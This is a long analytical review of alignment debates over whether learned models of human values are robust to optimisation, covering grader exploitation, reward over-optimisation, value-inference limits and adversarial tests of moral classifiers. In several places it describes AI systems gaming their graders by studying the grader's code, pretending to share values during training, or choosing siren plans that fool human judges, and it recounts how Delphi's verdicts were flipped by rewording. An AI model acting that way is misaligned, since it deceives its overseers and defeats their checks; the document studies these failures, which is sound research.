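This debate mixes the question of how a trained agent makes decisions with the question of how training leads it to make them that way. Turner's argument is about how the agent makes decisions, and he doesn't object to developers using a grader during training to teach an AI to care about diamonds. He says that reward changes the AI's habits but need not become its goal. One commenter gave the example of training an agent to do a backflip by asking people to judge its attempts. The trained agent can do backflips without working out what the judges would think.

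The argument is a convincing account of decision-making in systems that explicitly search for the highest score, such as the planner described earlier. Even in these systems, the search does little harm if the grader's errors are small for every plan. Turner accepts that safe graders exist in theory but doubts that anyone will find one. He personally estimated a chance of about 95 per cent that developers would not train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent. Shah thought a good grader could be harder to fool than Turner assumed, because it could examine the reasoning behind a plan and even the actor's whole training history.

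It can also be difficult to tell which kind of agent a system is. Turner sketched a program for an AI that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts one if it raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah said that this looked like an ordinary search for high scores. Turner replied that an AI rewarded for making diamonds would learn to generate plans for making diamonds, whereas an AI rewarded for high grades would learn to generate plans such as studying the grader's code. Shah agreed that their training histories would lead them to generate different plans, but said that a claim that one is safer then has to rest on how developers trained it, which Turner's comparison had left out.

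Turner thinks developers need much less from a grader during training. His follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" and argues that an AI could plausibly learn good values without it. The grader has to give sensible rewards in the situations that occur in training, but it doesn't have to be right about every plan the AI could imagine. A training run with 10 million episodes needs 10 million reasonable grades, far fewer than the 10^20 possible plans in the earlier example.

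However, those 10 million episodes are not a random sample, because the AI increasingly produces whatever scored well before, including any behaviour that the grader overrated. This can cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, even if the model being trained has no desire for a high score and does not know that a reward model exists. Turner's proposal therefore removes the agent's own search for errors in the value model, but training can still reinforce behaviour that the value model overrates. Experiments can test whether current systems also learn to pursue their graders' scores.

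In an exchange with Shah, one commenter defended Turner by arguing that his design requires fewer things to go right. An agent with values of its own only has to learn to care about the right thing, whereas a grader-optimiser must learn to care about the grader's output and must also be unable to exploit the grader. Shah replied that both designs depend on people being able to judge an AI's plans correctly. If people can't do this, they will reward the wrong thoughts and instil the wrong values, but if they can, they can also build a reliable grader. He acknowledged that this argument was loose, because an 80 per cent solution might be good enough to instil a value, while a grader that an agent is trying to fool might need to be more than 99 per cent of the way there. If so, Turner's design would have a real advantage, but neither side offered evidence about how accurate training would have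 to be.

After training, a grader-optimiser still needs a grader that can withstand every new plan it thinks of as it becomes more intelligent, while an agent with good values could in principle work without a grader. Shah doubted that it would be safe to let such an agent make itself more intelligent, since many people would probably ruin their own minds if they could edit their brains. He thought that a good grader would reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

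By the end of the exchange, the commenter still found agents with their own values more promising, because they would want to keep pursuing those values, while a grader-optimiser would need an external restraint that it had no wish to keep. Shah leaned towards grader-optimisers for cases when people don't yet know what they want. Someone who trains an AI to value diamonds has to choose diamonds over sapphires in advance, but a grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps people decide between them.

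## The view that learned models of human values can be accurate enough

Turner's proposal removes the need for a grader that is robust to every plan an agent thinks of. Other critics of Yudkowsky expect that learned models of human values will be accurate enough to use, or at least that their errors would be tolerable. Machine learning has closely copied other complicated things, and these critics doubt that human values are an exception.

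### Generated faces

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes Yudkowsky's use of the word "fragile" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In her view, his example of a civilisation without boredom shows only that human values can't survive the complete loss of a component. She compares this to faces, which are fragile in the same sense because a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet software trained on photographs of faces doesn't leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and an adult writing down human values from memory might also miss a component. Grace suspects that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after machine learning changed the method.

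Her evidence is a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist. She shows eight unselected portraits, and they all look normal. She admits she once saw a face made of neon green goo, but thinks developers could make such failures very rare. If an AI system learned her values as well as this software has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

Grace also doubts that the remaining differences would matter much. People already differ in their values, and one person might reach different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and a future shaped by an AI system with values in that range would be no worse on average than one shaped by other people. She asks what value function could be close enough to a human's to survive extensive training and still lead to disaster. Valuing satisfaction slightly too much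 relative to joy doesn't seem disastrous. In the model of household spending, moderate errors in the weights did little harm, which supports her view. She makes an exception for an AI system that only pretends to share the intended values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was unimpressed by the portraits. He wanted to see the image that a model rates as most face-like, and expected it not to look human. His objection depends on the difference between the portrait software's two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores pictures by how closely they resemble real photographs. The generator is trained to produce pictures that score highly. The website shows the generator's pictures, but a value model is more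 like the discriminator, and an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest.

One of Grace's defenders pointed out that setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary face. A critic answered that probability was the wrong thing to maximise. The most probable essay under a language model is a single word, or the same word repeated after adjusting for length. Finding an excellent essay requires a measure of quality that stays accurate for essays unlike the ones it was fitted to. Another commenter predicted, without testing it, that maximising the discriminator's score would produce images at least as strange as those of DeepDream, an early program that altered pictures to strengthen an image classifier's responses.

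Grace's comparison is still good evidence against one version of the fragility argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns features missing from the proxy, and the portraits suggest that a trained model can pick up features nobody thought to list. Another of her defenders made this point while accepting that it is very hard to build a classifier that withstands an adversarial search. However, anyone can see when a generated face is wrong, whereas a terrible plan for the world might look wonderful to its human judges, and the training data would then contain the judges' error.

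Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of a near miss in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI system whose strange version of curiosity leads it to preserve humanity, but edited to its liking, much as people might edit agonising parasites out of nature. They argue that flourishing people are rarely the most efficient way to achieve any other goal, so people will flourish only if an AI system cares about exactly that. Grace assumes that training leaves small errors throughout a humanlike set of values, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce a different set of drives that overlaps with the human one. We can't tell from the portraits which of these training would produce.

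### Whether value specification proved easy

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made one part of the alignment problem, value identification, easier than MIRI's researchers expected. Value identification requires a function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI system that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent.

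GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, and he offered to bet on it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the problem was completely solved.

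Much of the dispute that followed was about what MIRI's researchers had said before. Barnett cites a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett concludes that MIRI expected two separate difficulties, specifying the right objective and making an AI system pursue it, and that GPT-4 was evidence against the first.

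Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his account, the complexity of human values matters because developers must get something complicated into the system's preferences, which is harder than getting something simple into them. He argued that better predictions don't help much with this, and compared them to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine. He later added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his old essay about a wish that goes wrong, to deny that it had ever been about what AI systems could understand.

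The documents support part of each account. MIRI researchers wrote in their 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, that writing out people's full intentions for a machine was "implausible if not impossible". They proposed that AI systems learn values from data instead, and warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals might not pursue them. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) limited his thesis to AI systems that have to do the right thing without further information from humans, which excludes a language model trained on human writing.

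Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated what learning from examples could achieve. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, he ridiculed the idea of teaching a neural network chess from winning and losing games. One critic has observed that the chess program AlphaZero later learned in roughly this way. The essay also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky predicted that such machines would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage the essay quotes, that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures. But this doesn't establish that his design was safe, since a recogniser can identify expressions on ordinary faces more accurately than people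 do and still have adversarial inputs.

The commenters also argued about how developers could use a model like GPT-4. One summarised Barnett as saying that the objective could now be very short, because code could just ask GPT what is good. A defender of MIRI answered that code for dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever picks up would be just as short. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could follow the system's whole train of thought.

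The distinction between knowing and caring matters less for a system that explicitly maximises a value model's scores, because it already pursues whatever the model scores highly. The danger is that some of those scores are wrong. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions are evidence about typical inputs, as the portraits were. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than a human's, and notes that Yudkowsky's essay about wishes was about the judgements in an ordinary person's brain. Yet a model only as accurate as a person could still wrongly give a high score to one of Armstrong's siren worlds.

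One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most readers meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after some idealised process of reflection. GPT-4's answers can report the first directly but would only be guesses about the second.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, according to *IABIED Book Review*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, an interviewer asked Soares why mostly helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, and he answered with an analogy to human evolution. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's version of the analogy in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). In his paraphrase, someone who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans could not have predicted ice cream or sex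 with contraception, and someone who knew how an AI system was trained could predict just as little about what it will want once it is far more powerful.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks the analogy with evolution fails in an important way. Natural selection couldn't direct human motives straight at reproductive fitness, because our ancestors didn't have that concept. Current AI systems, he argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, must grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness at a very early stage. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the system's motives.

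In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics have no standard argument to rebut. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force if critics don't treat good behaviour from any current model as evidence against their view. But one commenter on Barnett's earlier essay, who shared Yudkowsky's view, said he would change his mind if there were language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even with no separate filter on inputs or outputs. That would test how models behave under adversarial search, which ordinary questions to a chatbot don't test.

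### Simple functions and thin spikes

In their existence proof, Cross and colleagues add a thin spike to V at the worst possible state. An optimist can reply that training would hardly ever produce such a function, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their data, and V with a spike is more complicated than V alone.

A simplicity prior is one way to turn this into a probability. It gives a function f a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Suppose a program for V takes 1,000 bits, the world has 20 dimensions, and a spike fills one of the 2^20 blocks made by halving the range of every dimension. Describing a spike takes 20 bits to identify its block and, say, 10 more for the instruction to add it.

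| Value model | Program length | Weight relative to V |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1,000 bits | 1 |
| V with a spike in one particular block | 1,030 bits | about 1 in a billion |
| V with a spike in any one of the blocks | 1,030 bits each | about 1 in 1,000 in total |

A function with a spike at exactly the worst state is extremely rare. A spike at some state or other is about a million times more likely, because there are about a million states where it could be. An optimiser would choose the state with the spike, which on average is no better than a state picked at random. That would be a disaster if, as Yudkowsky believes, almost all random arrangements of matter are worthless.

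However, the figure of 10 bits is arbitrary, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. In a programming language where adding a spike takes 1 bit, the total weight rises to one half. If it takes 40 bits, the weight falls to about one in a trillion. Cross and colleagues make the same point more generally. They cite evidence from 2020 that machine learning favours simple functions, but explain that a simplicity prior can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small, depending on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Nobody knows which such machine corresponds to a real training process, so researchers cannot use the prior to calculate a probability.

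A bias towards simplicity may also favour the wrong function. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that the intended goal's complexity matters only relative to that of its rivals. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to specify and a rival that fits the training data equally well takes 990, the rival gets about a thousand times the weight. A system that understands the world better can describe both goals more briefly, but if the descriptions shrink to 100 and 90 bits, the ratio stays the same. One plausible rival is "whatever a human judge would approve of", which agrees with V whenever the judges are right and can be wrong without containing any spike. A bias towards simplicity therefore gives some protection against isolated, arbitrary errors, but little against a simple misunderstanding of what the judges meant.

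### Imperfect optimisers

Even a badly flawed value model does little damage if nothing searches hard enough to find the flaws. Grace points out that perfect maximisation is computationally impossible, so any real system is at most what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent, while a much stronger one might keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

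She thinks many useful systems could stay near the weak end. A household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a strange new way to do it. An AI system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable would forecast sales without inventing nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains.

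Grace also expects buyers to prefer less goal-directed systems. If hard optimisation of a slightly wrong goal has bad side effects, she expects customers to notice the smaller ones and choose something more predictable. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers, so the market would probably choose systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society.

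Two AI safety researchers debated a blunter version of the argument online. The sceptic compared warnings about perfect optimisers to a warning that bombs would eventually form a black hole if people kept making them bigger. That is true in the limit but irrelevant to the bombs anyone will build. He added that training a network to classify a standard set of small photographs would never produce a malicious superintelligence, even with a training algorithm many times better than today's, because the network would memorise the photographs long before it learned anything about the world.

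His opponent said he would make the same claims about systems that were merely much better than humans at pursuing goals. He added that if he knew bombs above some unknown size would destroy the Earth, he would think that an excellent reason to stop building bigger ones until someone found a safe design. He wanted a better argument for safety than the weakness of current optimisers, because he expected future ones to be stronger.

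The earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar actions supports him on one point, since the search did harm even though it was far from perfect. The sceptic can still answer that an equally strong optimiser would do no harm with a more accurate value model.

Some optimists expect failures to be odd rather than disastrous. One blogger argues that developers train language models by rewarding good behaviour in particular kinds of situation, not by giving them a goal to pursue regardless of the consequences. A model that learns the wrong lesson might then act at random, or produce strange but harmless results in a few situations. To cause a catastrophe, training would have to reinforce behaviour that reliably leads to one, and catastrophes are a small fraction of the ways things can go wrong.

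A commenter replied that this describes chatbots better than the agents that companies are trying to build. Customers want a system that works on a task until it is finished, and if training doesn't make it persistent, a developer can add a few lines of code that keep reminding it of its goal. The blogger agreed that developers could keep such agents focused, but they still disagreed about how badly an agent might misunderstand the goal. The commenter also observed that a superintelligent system would face situations far outside its training, where its good behaviour so far is a weak guide to how it would act.

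In another online discussion, a participant thought that a well-intentioned superintelligence could make mistakes but was unlikely to make catastrophic ones, and would do more good than harm overall. He asked another participant whether the world would be better off if a friend became ten times more intelligent. The second participant thought not, because human mistakes do limited damage when people are so bad at carrying out their plans. He gave Stalin's collectivisation of farms as a case where a ruler had the power to act on a mistaken idea. The first participant asked whether he would therefore make his friends less intelligent, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if their present level were ideal. He replied that people probably would be safer from themselves if they were less intelligent.

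## The view that there is no exact set of human values to match

Yudkowsky and his optimistic critics disagree about how closely a learned U can match V, but most of them assume that V exists. If people's values don't fix a score for every possible outcome, then some outcomes have no true score to compare with U's.

One reason for doubt, given in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that utility functions neglect the possible incommensurability of human values. Two goods are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Suppose someone thinks a career in music would be neither better nor worse for her than a career in law. If V scored each career, the two scores would have to be equal, so a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Many people in her position would still not consider law better, so no single function V describes their judgments.

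Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, developed a broader version of the objection in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays he began in 2021. He had meant to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but came to think that framing the problem this way led him to talk nonsense. People are physical systems, and their brains don't contain a written list of their values. Extracting a person's values requires first deciding what counts as part of the person, what to do when they say different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to new situations. Different decisions lead to different values, and Steiner thinks none of them is uniquely correct.

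### Several readings of the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from that R.

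Suppose a woman smokes at parties and refuses cigarettes at home.

| Reading | What she wants | At home | At parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | never to smoke | follows her wish | acts against it |
| Inhibited | always to smoke | acts against her wish | follows it |
| Fully rational | to smoke only at parties | follows her wish | follows it |
| Perverse | to smoke only at home | acts against her wish | acts against it |
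| Creature of habit | nothing | follows habit | follows habit |

Every reading predicts exactly what she does, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The first two are both believable, but they call for opposite kinds of help. A robot that accepted the first would keep cigarettes away from her at parties, while a robot that accepted the second would offer her a cigarette at home.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Reversing both the wants and the planner turns the weak-willed reading into the inhibited one, and vice versa. A short program can carry out the reversal, so the two readings are about equally complex. If they differed by 5 bits, the simplicity prior described earlier would favour the shorter by 32 to 1, but there is no reason to think the shorter one is right.

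The last three readings are probably simpler than either, since a few lines of code can construct them from the behaviour. A believable account of a real person needs far more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a believable reading.

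People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. An AI system would need such assumptions too. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, considers whether machine learning could discover people's biases and rewards together, and gives the answer "Not without more assumptions."

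One reader objected that a few obvious assumptions would rule out most of the absurd readings, and that the remaining uncertainty might be small. This is a fair reply to the essay's title, but the result still depends on which assumptions are chosen. Reward models, for example, already use the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that annotators' mistakes are random. If annotators usually pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies, a model trained on their choices will score flattery higher, whether they value flattery or merely have a weakness for it.

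Another reader similarly objected that Steiner's essays showed only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. An example in Armstrong's *Humans have no values* answers this more directly. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. It might value the first button, in which case the switch makes it malfunction, or it might value whichever button the switch currently selects. Further investigation can't decide between these because the agent's entire program is already known.

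Unlike this agent, people can describe what they want. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. *Reward learning summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that resolving such problems is closer to defining human values than to discovering them.

### Comparing interpretations with each other

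Steiner still wants to explain why Goodhart's law works so well in familiar cases. In one of his examples, trainers rewarded their dolphins for each piece of litter they removed from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers can see that something went wrong without a complete V, because any sensible account of their values includes a wish for a clean pool.

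Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone helps predict her behaviour in a wide range of situations, and helps enough to justify the extra complexity. Preferring two bananas to one might qualify. It wouldn't if her answer changed whenever someone reworded the question or reordered the arguments. Competent preferences can conflict, as when someone wants both to eat bacon and to stay slim, so an outcome that violates one of them isn't always a mistake. He thinks the verdict is clear when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, as with the dolphin trainers.

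He therefore compares different reasonable interpretations of what people want with each other, instead of comparing a proxy with the truth. Goodhart's law becomes the claim that making the world extremely good according to one interpretation is often bad according to the others. He calls this "Relative Goodhart", and the usual version "Absolute Goodhart". An advantage of the relative version is that researchers can, at least in principle, work out how each interpretation would score an outcome, whereas nobody has access to V.

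The change also affects how an AI system should make decisions. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Its average rating is 101.8, while an ordinary meal that all ten models rate at 7 averages 7. If exactly one model were correct, and each were equally likely to be correct, the standard approach would be to average the ratings and choose the strange meal. But if no model is the correct one, the system doesn't have to average. It could instead compare the meals by their lowest ratings and choose the ordinary meal, whose lowest rating is 7 while the strange meal's is 2.

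Steiner thinks the system should choose such a rule by learning people's "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about how others interpret them and settle conflicts among their wants. For example, he likes both dancing and the taste of sugar, but he wouldn't want an AI system to conclude that he should stay at home for ever eating sugar. This method is circular, as he admits, because a system needs some initial interpretation of people before it can learn how they want it to interpret them. Its conclusions may depend on that initial interpretation.

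The final essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, argues that a value-learning system only needs to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", rather than hit a tiny target. This weakens one argument for fragility, because if many sets of values are acceptable, a small difference between U and any one of them may not be an error. Grace made a similar argument from the range of values that people already hold.

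Optimisation could still be dangerous if there is no exact set of human values. One of Steiner's readers observed that the usual argument assumes the best case for optimists, in which such a set exists, and concludes that proxies are dangerous even then. Without one, the problem is at least as hard. Steiner lists several parts of his programme that nobody knows how to carry out, such as comparing preferences that two models express in different concepts. Armstrong agrees with Steiner that human preferences are underdefined. According to a commenter on the final essay, though, he still thinks the end result has to be a utility function, because an agent that maximises one has no reason to change itself.

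### What survives of the curse

Part of the earlier statistical argument holds even if V does not exist. Steiner shows this with curve fitting. Suppose people rate a household robot 0, 1 and 2 when it gives a child zero, one and two hours of homework help a week. Many curves pass exactly through these three points, including the three below.

| Hours of help | Straight line | Curve that bends up | Curve that bends down |
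|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 82 | −62 |

The curves almost agree between the data points but differ greatly at ten hours. A robot that relied on the second curve would give far too much help, and anyone could show the mistake by asking people to rate ten hours of help. "Error" here means the gap between the rating a model predicts and the rating people give. The optimiser's curse applies to that gap whether or not the ratings express a deeper V.

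The noise is unequal, as in Yudkowsky's case of the ten actions. Steiner points out that models tend to agree near the data and diverge far from it, so a proper correction for the curse favours familiar options.

The homework example leaves out how someone turns a messy physical situation into points on a graph. If the rating for ten hours depends on how the researcher words the question, there may be no single point for the curve to match. Predicting ratings accurately isn't enough either, because a model that predicted every rating perfectly would correctly predict a high rating for a plan that held a pleasant picture in front of the raters' camera.

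### Moral theories at the extremes

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander (2018) compares people's concepts to classifiers trained on the same ambiguous examples. One person's idea of happiness might rest on quality of life and another's on positive emotions. They agree about whether most of the people they meet are happy, and neither notices the difference until they consider an unusual case.

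Alexander thinks moral theories work in the same way. They all fit the same everyday judgements, such as that it is wrong to rob a neighbour, so in ordinary life it hardly matters which theory someone holds. He calls these ordinary situations "Mediocristan" and those where the theories conflict "Extremistan", names he borrows from the writer Nassim Taleb. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure might want to convert all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue experiencing euphoria, which followers of most other moral theories would consider a catastrophe. A system that maximises any one theory will end up in Extremistan, because the outcomes that score highest under that theory are there.

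Divergence at the extremes isn't enough to produce a catastrophe, however. Suppose the scores that two theories give to a million possible actions are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The best action under the first theory scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Under the second theory, that action scores 4.4 on average, while the top action scores about 4.9. The theories will probably rank different actions first, but the top action under each would still be excellent by the standards of the other.

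The universe of euphoric tissue is different because it uses up all the matter that would go to friendship, knowledge or freedom under other theories. Those goods are like the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest when one theory's goods displace those of the others.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that the parts of happiness can conflict well before the extremes. It argues that the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity, so even in ordinary life people give up some positive emotion for more meaning. But such conflicts would show up in annotators' judgements, so developers would be more likely to notice them than conflicts that appear only in situations nobody has yet met.

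New technology can also make a moral concept stop applying. Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A model splinters when the concepts behind someone's goals break down, as the concept of the ether did in physics. A rule about respecting a person's wishes might break down if people could make copies of themselves that wanted different things.

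### Human judgement as a target

Wei Dai argued in 2018 that people's moral judgement probably has the same weaknesses as a machine-learning model. Nobody designed the brain with the distant future in mind, and experience has tested its judgements only in a narrow range of situations. Dai had once pictured human errors as rare software bugs, but he came to think it more likely that people judge sensibly only within a small range of possible situations.

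An AI system could push people out of that region even while trying to help them. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer entertainment more addictive than any video game. If someone asked it for the best argument on a moral question, it might give one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai warned that a system trying to find out what people like most could in effect be searching for adversarial inputs to their values.

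One reader asked how a value system could be wrong about itself. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match what people see in the picture, but human values have no outside standard to match. The reader argued that even random responses to alien situations wouldn't be mistakes, since every basic value is arbitrary in the sense that no further reason supports it.

Dai admitted that he had no formal definition of a mistaken value, but thought some values were clearly less arbitrary than others. In his view, a value that someone learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, is more her own than a value she acquired because a cosmic ray struck her brain. He thought random responses to unfamiliar situations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. He also suggested that people value things as their mental models represent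 them, so a judgement can be wrong because the model behind it is wrong. He thought many ineffective charities may succeed by exploiting the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does.

Another reader argued that if people can never recognise the inputs that mislead them, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their complete values were never really misled. But people may recognise a misleading argument only after a month of calm discussion with friends. An AI system that acts on their first reaction will already have acted by then, and recognising the mistake won't undo the effects.

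A stronger reply to Dai is that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their competence. One researcher observed that such reasoning has already worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that people can check their intuition and reasoning against each other, and that this often protects them from manipulation by others. He doubted that this protection would hold against much stronger optimisation, since intuition and reasoning can both err in the same direction.

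There is little direct evidence on this point. One blogger cited an experiment in which researchers slightly altered pictures of dogs until neurons in a monkey's visual cortex responded as if to a pressure gauge. The neurons were about as easy to mislead as an artificial network trained to resist such attacks. The blogger concluded that his concept of "ethical" was probably no more robust, reasoning that the areas of the cortex all have much the same structure. This is a large leap from a finding about vision to a conclusion about morality. He also noted that the altered pictures presumably fooled only that particular monkey, and wondered whether the median response of a hundred people would be harder to exploit.

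If Dai is even partly right, a value model could copy human moral judgement perfectly and still be dangerous to maximise. Suppose people would score the best honest plan 0.9 both at first sight and after a year's investigation. They would score a siren plan, like Armstrong's siren worlds, 1 at first sight and 0 after the investigation. An optimiser that maximises a perfect model of first impressions will choose the siren plan. The earlier guarantee, that the loss is at most twice the largest error, still holds if V means people's first impressions, and the loss is then zero. But the loss is 0.9 if V means their judgement after investigating.

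### What still counts as an error

Dai's replies suggest a standard that doesn't require a complete V. A score is too high if people would reject it under conditions they consider better for judging, such as having more information and time and nobody trying to manipulate them. An exploitable error is then an input that the value model scores far above the rating people would give under those conditions. Steiner's test, whether the outcome is bad under other reasonable interpretations, will often give the same answer. By either test, researchers could say that a value model was wrong to give a high score to a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces.

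The two tests can also fail to give any answer. Steiner raises the question of whether it would be good for people to have their minds copied into a computer by a process that destroys their brains. Similar people might disagree, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she read certain books. If better conditions for judging don't remove the disagreement, a value model makes no error whether it approves or disapproves of the procedure. Steiner would rather an AI system kept the world away from situations where interpretations of human values differ so much. But a commenter on his final essay pointed out that every available option may be unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies.

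A system can reach its answers in the wrong way even when no particular answer would be wrong. Steiner imagines a system that settles every evenly balanced moral question in whichever direction produces more paperclips. Each decision would be defensible by itself, but people would have good reason to object to the pattern.

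## Evidence on whether models of moral judgement have exploitable errors

Value models usually judge ordinary cases well, but this doesn't show how they handle inputs found by deliberate search, or whether larger models handle them better. Researchers can test this by holding a value model fixed and searching for inputs it gets wrong.

### Classifiers of moral judgement

An early test was ETHICS, a data set that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. In its commonsense morality section, a model reads a short description of what someone did and decides whether it was wrong. RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on examples from the data set, got 90.4 per cent of the ordinary test questions right but only 63.4 per cent of a harder set, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the harder questions by adversarial filtering, which favours questions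 that other models tend to get wrong. The filtering was a mild form of search, because it only selected among questions that people had already written.

Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. Its developers initially reported that people agreed with about 92 per cent of its answers. Users of the public demonstration soon found that they could change its verdict on a terrible act from disapproval to approval by adding that the act would make everyone happy.

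General-purpose language models can now answer such questions without special training, but their answers can still depend on the wording. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a talk (Dragan 2024, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*). Someone asked a model whether it would merely make people think they were happy if really improving their lives was too costly. The model answered no when it was asked for a yes or no and an explanation, saying that the happiness would be fake, but it answered yes when it was asked only for a yes or no. One example can't show how common such reversals are.

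Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, gave 200 ETHICS questions to three general-purpose models. Google's Gemma 2 scored 81 per cent with 9 billion parameters and 78 per cent with 27 billion, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 62.5 per cent with 8 billion. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

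### Agents trained to behave morally

Singh mainly asked whether moral training survives hostile instructions. He trained the three models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray each other. Some agents received only the game's payoffs. Others also received a reward for moral actions, or a score from another language model for the quality of their moral reasoning.

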